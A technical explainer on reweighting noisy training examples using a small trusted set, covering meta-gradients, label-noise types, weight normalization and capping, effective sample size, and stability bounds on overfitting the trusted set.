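# Regularizing the outer objective when a small trusted set reweights training data

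## How a trusted set reweights a larger dataset, and how it is overfitted

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as photographs tagged with the object they show. Good labels are expensive because someone competent has to check each one. Cheaper labels come from crowdworkers, search engines or the text sellers put next to product photos, and many are wrong. A large neural network can memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones, which makes it do worse on new examples.

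Many projects have a large dataset with unreliable labels and a small one with reliable labels. Suppose a team has 50,000 photographs with cheap labels and pays an expert to label another 300. The 300 are the trusted set (papers also call it the meta set or the clean validation set) and the 50,000 are the large set. One way to use both is to train on the large set but multiply each example's loss, the number that measures how far the model's output is from the label, by an example weight. The team uses the trusted set to work out these weights. Ideally, a mislabelled photograph gets a weight near zero.

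Reweighting can work very well. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They changed 40% of the labels at random and kept 1,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. Training on the trusted set alone gave 47% test accuracy, ordinary training on the corrupted labels gave 68%, and reweighted training gave 87%.

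A few hundred trusted examples now steer all of training, so the weights can overfit them. This has happened if the loss on the trusted set keeps falling while the loss on new examples rises. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, observed this with 2,000 weights and 200 trusted images of handwritten digits. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) reports a rising test loss even with 1,000 trusted images for 2,000 weights, once the number of optimization steps is large enough. Nearly all the controlled evidence on this problem comes from small image classifiers, and most of it is from before 2025.

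### The two objectives

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of example $i$ in the large set, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $i$ runs from 1 to $n$. Write $t_j(\theta)$ for the loss of trusted example $j$, with $j$ running from 1 to $m$. In the example above $n$ is 50,000 and $m$ is 300. Given some weights $w$, training solves the inner objective:

$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

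The outer objective, or meta-objective, picks the weights whose trained model does best on the trusted set:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

The weights affect the trusted loss only through the model they produce. Ren and colleagues require them to be zero or more, because a negative weight makes training push that example's loss up, which tends to be unstable.

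Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every candidate set of weights, which is infeasible with 50,000 weights. Practical methods instead alternate between a small training step on the model and a small step on the weights until training ends. Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

### Deriving the meta-gradient

The step on the weights needs the meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to each example weight. For a single training step it takes three lines. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\ell_i$ at the current parameters, meaning the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest. A training step of size $\alpha$ moves the parameters to

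$$\theta'(w)=\theta-\alpha\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

Raising $w_i$ a little therefore shifts the new parameters by $-\alpha g_i$ per unit of weight. To find what this does to the trusted loss, take the dot product of that shift with $\bar g$, the mean gradient of the trusted losses at $\theta'$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_j\big(\theta'(w)\big)=\bar g\cdot\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,\bar g\cdot g_i$$

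Gradient descent on the weights, with a step of size $\beta$, subtracts this quantity:

$$w_i\ \leftarrow\ w_i+\alpha\beta\;\bar g\cdot g_i$$

An example's weight changes in proportion to the dot product of its gradient and the mean gradient on the trusted set. The weight rises when the two gradients point the same way, because training on the example then also lowers the trusted loss, and falls when they point in opposite directions.

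Suppose the mean trusted gradient is (1, 0). An example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with it and gains weight, while one with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of −0.6 and loses weight. The second components, 0.6 and 0.8, don't affect the dot products because the trusted gradient's second component is 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one unit of weight on the first example moves the parameters by (−0.08, −0.06) and lowers the trusted loss by about 0.08. One unit on the second moves them by (0.06, −0.08) and raises the loss by about 0.06.

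Why should a wrong label produce a gradient that points the wrong way? Ren and colleagues show that in a simple layered network the dot product breaks up into a sum over layers, where each term multiplies how similar the two inputs look to that layer by how similarly the two examples push on its output. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a cleaner version for very wide networks with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a squared loss. There the update for example $i$ is proportional to

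$$u_i\sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x_i,x_j)\,u_j$$

where $u$ is the model's output minus the label and $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs. Early in training the outputs are near zero, so each $u$ is just the label with its sign reversed. A dog labelled "dog" resembles trusted dogs with the same label and gains weight. A dog labelled "cat" resembles trusted dogs with the opposite label, and it loses weight. With 2,000 trusted images and 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, Zhang and colleagues recorded these directions during training and found two clearly separate groups: most correctly labelled examples had a push upward and most mislabelled ones a push downward. They also warn that small disturbances can tip the direction more easily when the trusted set is small.

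Some methods run many training steps before computing the loss on the trusted set, then differentiate back through all of those steps. This is called unrolled differentiation, and the one-step formula is its simplest case.

Either way, the trusted set affects a training step only through the mean of the trusted gradients. In the one-step formula, this mean is a single vector, $\bar g$, and an error in it affects the weights of all 50,000 examples.

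### Where the wrong labels go

The pattern of label errors affects how clearly the dot product separates good labels from bad ones. Researchers usually corrupt a clean benchmark themselves so that they know which labels are wrong, and they mostly use two patterns.

Under uniform noise, wrong labels fall evenly on all classes. In the definition of Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, each label has a probability $\eta$ of a fresh draw from all $K$ classes, the true one included. With ten classes and a rate of 40%, this leaves 64% of the labels correct and spreads 4% over each of the nine others. (Ren and colleagues draw only from the other classes, so their 40% leaves 60% correct.)

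Under flip noise, wrong labels always go to one or two fixed other classes. At a rate of 40% with one target class, for example, 60% of trucks are labeled as trucks and the other 40% are all labeled as cars. Because these errors are consistent, they are much harder to correct for than uniform noise. Ghosh and Lan calculate that learning becomes infeasible when a wrong label is as common as the right one, which happens at a noise rate of 50% if all errors go to one class, 67% if they go to two, and 100% for uniform noise. Some papers use "flip noise" for the two-class kind, which Ghosh and Lan call flip2, so a noise rate is hard to interpret without checking the paper's definition.

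Real label errors don't fit either pattern exactly. Researchers usually use Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs in 14 categories with labels taken from the sellers' text, to test whether a method works beyond synthetic errors.

### One weight per example, or one curve for all of them

Ren and colleagues give each example its own free weight, not tied to the weights of other examples. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the free weights with a weighting function, a very small neural network whose only input is an example's current loss and whose output is that example's weight. The network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and a sigmoid function that keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Counting bias terms, it has 301 adjustable numbers, however many examples the large set contains.

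To compute the meta-gradient, the method still takes the dot product $\bar g\cdot g_i$ for each example, but it adds the result to a sum instead of changing that example's weight directly. The sum adjusts the whole curve that maps loss to weight, so two examples with the same loss always get the same weight.

The weighting function leaves less room to overfit than a free weight for each example. With 50,000 free weights and 300 trusted examples, the outer objective has far more unknowns than observations. The optimizer can put weight on whichever examples in the large set happen to have gradients that cancel the remaining errors on those 300 images. Taken far enough, this amounts to training on the trusted set indirectly, and training on that set directly gave the 47% above. The weighting function can't single out an example, so a chance feature of $\bar g$ does damage only if it lines up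 with the average gradient of all the examples at some level of loss, which is much less likely.

A clean large set makes a good check on this argument, because with no wrong labels to find, reweighting has little to gain and any loss of accuracy is the price of the method. Shu and colleagues made the comparison with 1,000 trusted images:

| Test accuracy with no wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
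|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Free weights (Ren and colleagues) | 92.4% | 73.0% |
| Weighting function (Shu and colleagues) | 94.5% | 78.8% |

Free weights lower accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so only ten or so trusted images for each. The weighting function lowers it by about one point on both, and on CIFAR-100 that drop is within the spread between repeated runs. Ren and colleagues had seen a similar small drop and attributed it to "subsample bias", the difference between a small sample and the data it came from. That is probably not the whole explanation, because their rule also sets many weights to zero, so the model learns from fewer examples at each step. Shu and colleagues also tracked the weights of ten mislabelled images over successive passes through the data. The weights from their function settled,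 while the free weights kept fluctuating.

The small network weights each example by its loss alone, so it gives a mislabeled photograph and a hard but correctly labeled one the same weight if their losses are equal. Ghosh and Lan measured how well Meta-Weight-Net's weights rank correct examples above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, with a clean trusted set, the score was 0.96 under 40% uniform noise but 0.51, barely better than guessing, under 30% flip noise with one target class.

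Overfitting can also occur with a small weighting function. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta-Weight-Net overfitted markedly in their tests with noisy labels, though this may refer to memorizing wrong labels in the large set as much as to overfitting the trusted set.

### Chance, wrong trusted labels and planted examples

People tend to file three different problems under "overfitting the trusted set". They call for different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

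Chance is the mildest cause of overfitting. Even if every trusted label is right, 300 photographs are only a sample, and their mean gradient differs from the mean over all the photographs the model will be used on. To illustrate with made-up numbers, take one example in the large set and compute the dot product of its gradient with that of each trusted example. Suppose these dot products have a true mean of 0.1, so the example should get a little more weight, and a standard deviation of 1 across trusted examples. The average over $m$ trusted examples then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$. On a normal approximation, the update to the example's weight has the wrong sign about 38% of the time with 10 trusted examples, 16% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000. If all 50,000 examples in the large set were like this one, a trusted set of 10 would move about 19,000 of their weights in the wrong direction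 on average, and a trusted set of 1,000 would move about 40.

Each training step uses a small random batch of data, and the resulting errors largely cancel because the batch changes from step to step. The trusted set stays the same throughout, so its sampling error pushes the same weights in the same direction thousands of times. This is why a method can look fine early on and overfit later.

A stronger signal makes the wrong sign less likely. With a true mean of 0.5 instead of 0.1, ten trusted examples give the wrong sign only about 6% of the time. A similar effect may explain why Ren and colleagues needed so few trusted images on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped to a single class. Cutting the trusted set to 15 images reduced accuracy by only about two points, and using more than 100 gave no further improvement. Errors that all point to one class have a strong shared effect on the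 gradients, and 15 images were apparently enough to detect it. The same may not hold for subtler errors or for tasks with hundreds of classes.

Enlarging the trusted set does not correct for wrong labels in it if the new data is of the same quality. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if 40% of the trusted labels are wrong and each wrong one has the gradient (−1, 1), the mean trusted gradient moves from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4). The example with gradient (−0.6, 0.8), which should lose weight, now has a dot product of 0.2 with the mean and gains weight. A trusted set ten times larger with the same error rate has the same mean, so it produces the same mistake more reliably. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 trusted images and 60% uniform noise in the large set, Ghosh and Lan found that Meta-Weight-Net reached 63% accuracy when the trusted labels were clean and 56% when they were as noisy as the rest.

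The third problem is that an attacker may plant examples in the trusted set. Unlike chance or honest mistakes, an attacker can choose the example that moves the mean gradient furthest in the direction they want, and a plain mean doesn't limit how far one example can move it. Take nine honest trusted examples with gradient (1, 0) and one planted example with gradient (0, 10). The mean becomes (0.9, 1), and again the example that should lose weight gains it. Among 999 honest examples, the same planted example would barely change the mean, so a larger trusted set offers some protection, but only until the attacker plants more examples or finds ones with larger gradients. The trusted set is also an attractive target because corrupting a few of 300 trusted examples can redirect the weights of 50,000 training examples.

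Researchers have tried five kinds of remedy. The simplest is to restrict the weights by setting negative values to zero, capping large ones and making each batch of weights add up to a fixed total. Penalties and priors add a term to the outer objective that penalizes extreme or uneven weights, so that such weights need stronger evidence from the trusted set. A robust outer loss reduces the effect that a few wrong or planted trusted examples have on the mean gradient. Splitting the data keeps the examples that set the weights separate from those used to judge the result, or rotates the two roles, as *Deep Bilevel Learning* (2018) does by dividing fresh mini-batches into a training part and a validation part at every step. Early stopping freezes the weights, or ends training, before the method fits too closely to chance features of the trusted set.

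## Ren and colleagues, 2018: cutting off negative weights and normalizing the rest

Ren and colleagues set negative weights to zero and scale the rest in each batch so that they add up to one. They did this mainly to keep training stable, but it also limits how far a misleading trusted set can push the model in one step. A few examples can still end up with nearly all the weight, because the algorithm doesn't cap individual weights.

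### The algorithm step by step

Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch from the large set (100 images in their experiments) and another from the trusted set. Give every example in the large-set batch a weight of zero.
2. Compute the meta-gradient at these zero weights.
3. Take one step of size $\beta$ against the meta-gradient. Example $i$ now has the provisional weight $u_i=\alpha\beta\,\bar g\cdot g_i$.
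4. Set negative values to zero: $\tilde w_i=\max(u_i,0)$.
5. Divide by the total: $w_i=\tilde w_i/\sum_j\tilde w_j$. If the total is zero, leave all the weights at zero.
6. Train the model for one step on the weighted batch, then discard the weights.

Because the weights start at zero, an example's weight depends entirely on how well its gradient agrees with the trusted gradient. If they started at one, a small step would leave them all close to one, and the result would hardly differ from ordinary training. The drawback of starting at zero is that the algorithm has no default weighting, so when the trusted gradient is mostly noise, it bases all the weights on that noise. A method that starts from equal weights would stay near ordinary training in that case.

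Setting negative weights to zero prevents the instability mentioned earlier. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so a model could raise the loss on a negatively weighted example indefinitely.

Dividing by the total fixes the overall weight of each batch. Otherwise, batches that agreed more strongly with the trusted set would produce larger training steps, so the trusted set would control the learning rate as well. Ren and colleagues suspect that looking only one step ahead would make this learning rate too low. The division also cancels $\beta$, which multiplies every weight in the batch equally.

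Suppose a batch has five examples with dot products 0.8, 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.6. Their final weights are 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and would be the same if all five dot products were a thousand times smaller. This could be a problem late in training. As the model comes to fit the trusted images, the trusted gradient shrinks and increasingly reflects the peculiarities of those few images, but normalization keeps the weights from shrinking with it.

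Together, the two restrictions provide some protection against a badly wrong trusted gradient. Because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the gradient for the training step is always a weighted average of the gradients in the batch, which is drawn from the large set. It can't be longer than the longest of them, and it can only point in a direction that some mix of them produces.

### Fresh weights for every batch

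In the CIFAR-10 experiment with uniform noise, each image comes up more than a hundred times over 60,000 steps and gets a new weight each time. A wrong weight therefore lasts only one step, and an image that is useful only early in training can lose its weight later.

An image's weight also depends on the other images in the batch. It gets a weight of 0.2 if four others have the same dot product and the rest have a dot product of zero, but only about 0.017 if 59 others match it. This may be partly why the free weights kept fluctuating when Shu and colleagues tracked them. Shu and colleagues also object that the method produces no weighting function to reuse on another task.

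Although the algorithm discards the weights, the influence of the trusted set accumulates in the model's parameters. Ren and colleagues prove that the trusted loss never rises between steps if the steps are small enough and each uses the whole trusted set. They present this as a convergence guarantee. But the trusted loss also falls when a model overfits the trusted set, and the proof does not cover the loss on new examples.

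The proof also leaves out the normalization and contains a minor error. It bounds the squared length of a sum of vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which fails when the vectors point the same way. Correcting this reduces the permitted step size by a factor of the batch size but doesn't change the conclusion.

### The class-imbalance experiment

Ren and colleagues first tested the method on correctly labelled but imbalanced data. They took 5,000 images of fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with far more nines than fours. They split off a balanced trusted set of 10 images from the training data, so the method used no extra data. They compared the method with weighting each class by its inverse frequency, drawing balanced batches, picking the hardest nines, and assigning random weights.

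With 200 nines for every four, the error rate of the reweighted model rose by only about 2%, averaged over ten runs, while all the alternatives did much worse. At that ratio the data contains about 25 fours, and about 60% of batches have none. If the model is already biased toward predicting nines, training on more nines would raise the loss on a balanced trusted set, so the algorithm should skip many of these batches.

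Ten trusted images were enough here because they only had to show that both digits matter equally, which is much simpler than showing which of 50,000 labels are wrong.

### The label-noise experiments

Ren and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, with 40% uniform noise and 1,000 trusted images, on CIFAR-100 as well. On both datasets, they also tested a form of flip noise that mislabels images from every class as the same "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook objects. The noise rate was again 40%, but they used 10 trusted images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100.

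An obvious alternative to reweighting is fine-tuning, which means training on the large set as usual and then continuing for a while on the trusted images alone. The table gives test accuracy. The experiments used a different network for each noise type, so accuracies are comparable only within a column.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, flip | CIFAR-100, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
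| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Early stopping, then fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.6% | 58.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Reweighting with the trusted set | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

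As a control, Ren and colleagues also tried random weights. They drew a number from a normal distribution for each example, set the negative ones to zero and normalized the rest, without using the trusted set. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, this gave 86.1% accuracy, less than a point below the full method. So nearly all of the improvement from 68% to 87% required no information from the trusted set.

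Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regularizer, making it harder for the model to memorize individual labels. Under uniform noise, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image, so a model that can't memorize will tend to learn it.

Under flip noise, random weights are far less effective, and the trusted set clearly helps. But fine-tuning on the same trusted images, with early stopping, comes within 1.5 points of reweighting on CIFAR-10 and trails it by about four on CIFAR-100. Reweighting's gains over fine-tuning are worthwhile, but much smaller than its gains over ordinary training.

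Halfway through training, Ren and colleagues computed weights for images the model had never seen, some with flipped labels. Most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero.

### How many trusted images are enough?

On CIFAR-10 with flip noise, reweighting lost only about two points with 15 trusted images and gained nothing beyond 100. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images, but it kept improving as the set grew and caught up with reweighting at around 1,000.

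Ren and colleagues conclude that the trusted set works more like a regularizer than a source of training data. Fine-tuning uses the trusted images to teach the model what the classes look like, whereas reweighting uses them only to determine which labels to trust. So with more than about a thousand trusted images, fine-tuning becomes a serious alternative, and they suggest the two methods could be combined.

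The result is also mild evidence against severe overfitting. If the weights had badly overfitted the 15 trusted images, increasing the set to 100 should have gained more than two points. But the trusted labels were all correct, and Ren and colleagues have no equivalent curve for uniform noise or for CIFAR-100, where 15 trusted images would leave at least 85 classes without an example.

### Normalized weights can still concentrate

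Suppose five examples in a batch of 100 have a weight of 0.2 each and the other 95 have zero. The weights add up to one, as required, but the model is learning from five images. The effective sample size measures this:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When the weights add up to one, the numerator is 1. Here the denominator is $5\times0.2^2=0.2$, so the effective sample size is 5. With 100 equal weights of 0.01 it would be 100.

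The name "effective sample size" (ESS) makes sense if each example's gradient is a true value plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An average with fixed weights that add up to one then has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 = \sigma^2/\mathrm{ESS}$, the same as a plain average of $\mathrm{ESS}$ examples. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces ESS to a 1992 technical report by Kong on importance sampling, a way to estimate averages from weighted samples, and notes that people sometimes misuse ESS.

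The random weights in the control experiment have an effective sample size of about $1/\pi$ of the batch, or 32 examples out of 100. This fits the idea that random weights regularize, since a smaller effective batch makes training noisier.

Weight can easily concentrate on a few examples because the dot product grows with the length of an example's gradient. Late in training, the model fits most examples well and their gradients are tiny. If five examples have a dot product of 1 and the other 95 have 0.001, the five get nearly 0.2 each. The training step then multiplies each gradient by its weight, so an example whose gradient is ten times as long as another's, at the same angle to the trusted gradient, gets ten times the weight and moves the model a hundred times as far. The effective sample size uses only the weights, so it understates how concentrated the influence is.

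### What a cap guarantees

A cap is an upper limit $c$ on each weight. If the weights add up to one and none exceeds $c$, then

$$\sum_i w_i^2\ \le\ c\sum_i w_i\ =\ c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{ESS}\ \ge\ \frac1c$$

A cap of 0.05 therefore guarantees an effective sample size of at least 20. The minimum occurs when exactly 20 examples are at the cap. In a batch of 100, the cap can't go below 0.01, and at 0.01 every weight is equal, which is the same as ordinary training.

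The guarantee depends on the weights still adding up to one after capping, but dividing them by their total to restore that sum can undo the cap. If the five weights of 0.2 are each cut to 0.05, they total 0.25, and dividing by that total returns each weight to 0.2.

One alternative is to leave the total weight at 0.25. The effective sample size is still 5, but the gradient of the weighted loss is a quarter as large, so a bad batch does less harm. The other is to give the missing 0.75 to examples with weights at or near zero, which restores the guarantee but trains on examples judged unhelpful using the trusted set. Neither is clearly right, though the smaller step from the first option seems safer when the large set is very noisy.

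A cap on each weight does less to spread weight across examples when the total isn't fixed. Zhang and colleagues clip weights to the range 0 to 1 in their theory of training phases, and Shu and colleagues' sigmoid has the same range. But if five of 100 examples have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the effective sample size is still 5. A penalty on uneven weights serves the same purpose as a cap but acts more gradually.

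Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, show that maximizing the effective sample size is the same as minimizing the distance from equal weights. They also warn that a sample with a high effective sample size can still be useless, for example when all the points are nearly identical. Likewise, 20 mislabelled photographs with a weight of 0.05 each have an effective sample size of 20.

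### The case for clipping, and its cost

Ren and colleagues didn't test a cap on the weights. The best-developed argument for one comes from importance weighting, which uses examples from one distribution to estimate an average or train a model for another. The correct weight for each example is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Examples that are rare in the data but common in the target therefore get very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the result.

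*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) caps each weight $w$ at $\tau$, replacing it with $\min(w,\tau)$. For $N$ samples, the variance of the estimated average of a quantity $h$ is then at most $\tau\,\mathrm{E}[h^2]/N$, where the expectation is over the target distribution. A lower cap reduces this bound but introduces bias, because examples above the cap count for less than they should. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes a closely related scheme in which the estimate has no bias but possibly infinite variance when there is no cap, and is always zero when the cap is zero.

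Ionides finds that a cap of $\tau=\sqrt N$ is a good general choice when the average weight is 1. In a simulated example, $N^{0.25}$ caused too much bias in large samples and $N^{0.75}$ removed too little variance, while $\sqrt N$ came close to the best cap. In a batch of 100 with weights adding to one, the average weight is 0.01, so this rule would put the cap at about 0.1 and guarantee an effective sample size of at least 10. That's a rough starting point at best, since Ionides assumes the weights are correct. He also gives a way to choose $\tau$ from the sample, but it needs the correct weights too, so anyone reweighting with a trusted set would have to choose the cap on a separate tuning set.

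Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound the error of a trained model rather than of an average. Take losses between 0 and 1, weights with a mean of 1 and a maximum of $M$, and let $d$ be the mean squared weight. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ \text{weighted training loss}+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3N}+\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

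Since $N/d$ is approximately the effective sample size (ESS), the last term is about $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/\mathrm{ESS}}$. At 95% confidence, it is 0.24 for an ESS of 100, 0.55 for 20, and 1.09 for 5. A value of 1.09 makes the bound useless, because no loss can exceed 1.

The largest weight matters less than one might expect. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) points out that the ratio of two bell curves with almost the same centre is unbounded, but becomes large only far out in the tails, where there is hardly any data, so the mean squared weight stays close to 1.

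The same paper has evidence against clipping. On a simulated two-dimensional problem, Cortes and colleagues found that capping the largest weights made no difference until it affected the top 1%, and then it made the model worse. They expect a cap to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. In their test, they got better results by sorting the weights into groups by size and giving every example its group's average weight. Very small groups leave the weights unchanged, and a single group makes them all equal. They used cross-validation to choose a group size between these extremes.

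A tight cap suits label noise much better than class imbalance, so whether to cap depends on why the weights are large. With 40% label noise and a batch of 100, about 60 examples have correct labels. If all of them were equally useful, each would get a weight of about 0.017, so a cap of 0.05 would do little harm, and weights that reach it are suspect, especially if the trusted set is small. In the digits experiment, by contrast, a batch with one four and 99 nines is balanced only if the four has a weight of 0.5, and a cap of 0.05 would leave the nines with 95% of the weight.

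### A cap does not correct the direction

If weights are capped at 0.05, no example can contribute more than a twentieth of its gradient to a training step. This limits the damage when chance or manipulation gives a few examples very high weights, but it doesn't help when the meta-gradient is wrong for many examples at once.

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, a batch has 60 correctly labelled examples, each with gradient (0.8, 0.6), and 40 mislabelled ones, each with gradient (−0.6, 0.8). If the trusted labels are correct, the mean trusted gradient is (1, 0). The dot product with this gradient is 0.8 for each correctly labelled example and −0.6 for each mislabelled one. Cutting the negative weights to zero leaves the correctly labelled examples with equal shares of all the weight, so the effective sample size is 60.

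If 40% of the trusted labels are wrong, the mean trusted gradient moves to (0.2, 0.4). The dot products become 0.4 for the good examples and 0.2 for the bad ones. After normalization, each good example has a weight of 0.0125 and each bad one 0.00625, so the mislabelled examples now receive a quarter of the total weight. No weight is near the cap, and the effective sample size rises from 60 to 91.

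## Bao and colleagues, 2021: overfitting measured, and weight decay against it

Normalization and caps limit how far a trusted set can move the model in one step, but training reuses the same trusted examples for thousands of steps. Bao and colleagues worked out how overfitting grows with the number of steps and shrinks with the size of the trusted set. They then produced the overfitting in an experiment and reduced it with weight decay, a penalty that pulls values towards zero.

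### Replacing one trusted example

Their theory is based on a property called uniform stability on validation ("validation set" is their name for the trusted set). It concerns two runs of the method that learn weights and a model from the same large set but use trusted sets that differ in one example. The method is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if the two models' expected losses on a new example differ by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the new example and whichever trusted example changes. The expectation is over the method's random choices, such as the order in which it draws examples.

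A stable method can't overfit much, because

$$\big|\,\mathrm{E}[\text{loss on new examples}]-\mathrm{E}[\text{trusted loss}]\,\big|\ \le\ \epsilon$$

The proof swaps one photograph in the trusted set with a new one. Because both come from the same source, the swap doesn't change the expected loss on new examples. The gap is therefore the average difference between a photograph's loss when it is outside the trusted set and its loss when it is inside, and stability limits that difference to $\epsilon$.

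This argument assumes that the trusted examples and the new ones come from the same distribution, so it accounts for sampling error but not for wrong trusted labels. If 40% of the trusted labels are wrong, a small $\epsilon$ only guarantees that the model does about as well on new examples with equally bad labels as on the trusted ones.

Bao and colleagues don't discuss attacks, but their definition also limits the effect of planted examples. It covers every possible replacement of a single trusted example, so replacing $k$ of them one after another changes the expected loss on any new example by at most $k\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, five planted examples could raise it by at most 0.1. However, $\epsilon$ has to allow for the largest gradient that any permitted example can produce, so it is small only if something limits those gradients.

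### Why more steps mean more overfitting

Bao and colleagues analyse unrolled differentiation. Each example in the large set has a logit $\lambda_i$, a free number that the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into the example's weight. The method takes $T$ outer steps. Each one updates the logits after $K$ inner steps, and the model then restarts from its initial parameters.

Their main bound assumes that each outer step uses one randomly drawn trusted example and that the size of outer step $t$ is at most $a/t$ for some constant $a$. To find $\epsilon$, they compare two runs that use the same random draws but whose trusted sets differ in one example.

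1. The runs stay identical until they draw the example that differs. At each step the chance of this is $1/m$.
2. When they draw it, their logits can move apart by up to $2aL/t$. Here $L$ is the steepest slope that any example's loss can have as a function of the logits, after inner training.
3. At every other step, the existing difference can grow by a factor of up to $1+a\gamma/t$, where $\gamma$ limits how quickly that slope changes. The runs are now at different points, so even the same trusted example gives them different gradients.

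If $R$ is the range of the loss, and $a$ is at most $R/(2L^2)$, adding up these effects gives

$$\epsilon=\frac{2aL^2}{m}\left[\frac1\kappa\left(\Big(\frac{RT}{2aL^2}\Big)^{\kappa}-1\right)+1\right],\qquad \kappa=\frac{a\gamma(1-1/m)}{a\gamma(1-1/m)+1}$$

For fixed constants, the gap grows roughly as $T^\kappa/m$, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the trusted set size $m$ therefore roughly halves the gap.

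For example, if $R=1$, $2aL^2=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the formula simplifies to $(2\sqrt T-1)/m$. With 200 trusted examples, the gap is at most 0.095 after 100 outer steps, 0.31 after 1,000 and 0.995 after 10,000. The last bound is useless because a loss between 0 and 1 can't have a gap larger than 1.

The number of inner steps, $K$, enters through $L$ and $\gamma$. A small change in the logits shifts the model slightly at the first inner step, and each further step can magnify that shift by a factor of up to $1+\alpha\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the inner step size and $\rho$ is the largest curvature of the inner loss. $L$ can therefore grow as $(1+\alpha\rho)^K$, and $\gamma$ as $(1+\alpha\rho)^{2K}$.

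With $\alpha=0.3$, as in the experiment below, and $\rho=1$, the factor is about 14 after 10 inner steps and about $10^{58}$ after 512. So for long inner runs the theory can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. Bao and colleagues also construct a tiny network for which $L$ actually grows exponentially with $K$, so a tighter analysis can't remove this growth in general.

For simpler models whose inner loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, small enough gradient steps never push two models further apart, and the bound on the gap grows only as $K^2$. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, each step brings the two models closer together and the bound doesn't grow with $K$. Neural network losses generally satisfy neither condition.

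The number of weights can affect the bound only through $L$ and $\gamma$, so the bound doesn't directly explain why a weighting function should overfit less than free weights.

### Random search overfits less but fits worse

Random search is a much cruder way to use the trusted set. It draws $T$ sets of weights at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the one with the lowest trusted loss. (Bao and colleagues call this cross-validation, although it uses a single fixed split.) Their bound on its gap is

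$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2m}}$$

For $R=1$, $T=1{,}000$ and $m=200$, this bound is 0.13. The trusted loss of a candidate differs from its true loss by chance, with a standard deviation of at most $R/(2\sqrt m)$, or 0.035 here. The search tends to pick a candidate whose trusted loss is below its true loss, but the largest such gap among 1,000 candidates is on average at most about 3.7 standard deviations. Trying a million candidates would raise the bound only to 0.19, and the number of inner steps doesn't affect it.

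The size of the trusted set determines which bound is smaller. The table uses 1,000 outer steps or candidates and, for unrolled differentiation, the same made-up constants as before.

| Trusted examples | Unrolled differentiation | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.24 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

With these constants, the two bounds cross at about 1,100 trusted examples. Other constants would move the crossing point but not change the general pattern, because one bound shrinks as $1/m$ and the other as $1/\sqrt m$. By this measure, random search is safer when a small trusted set has to guide many steps.

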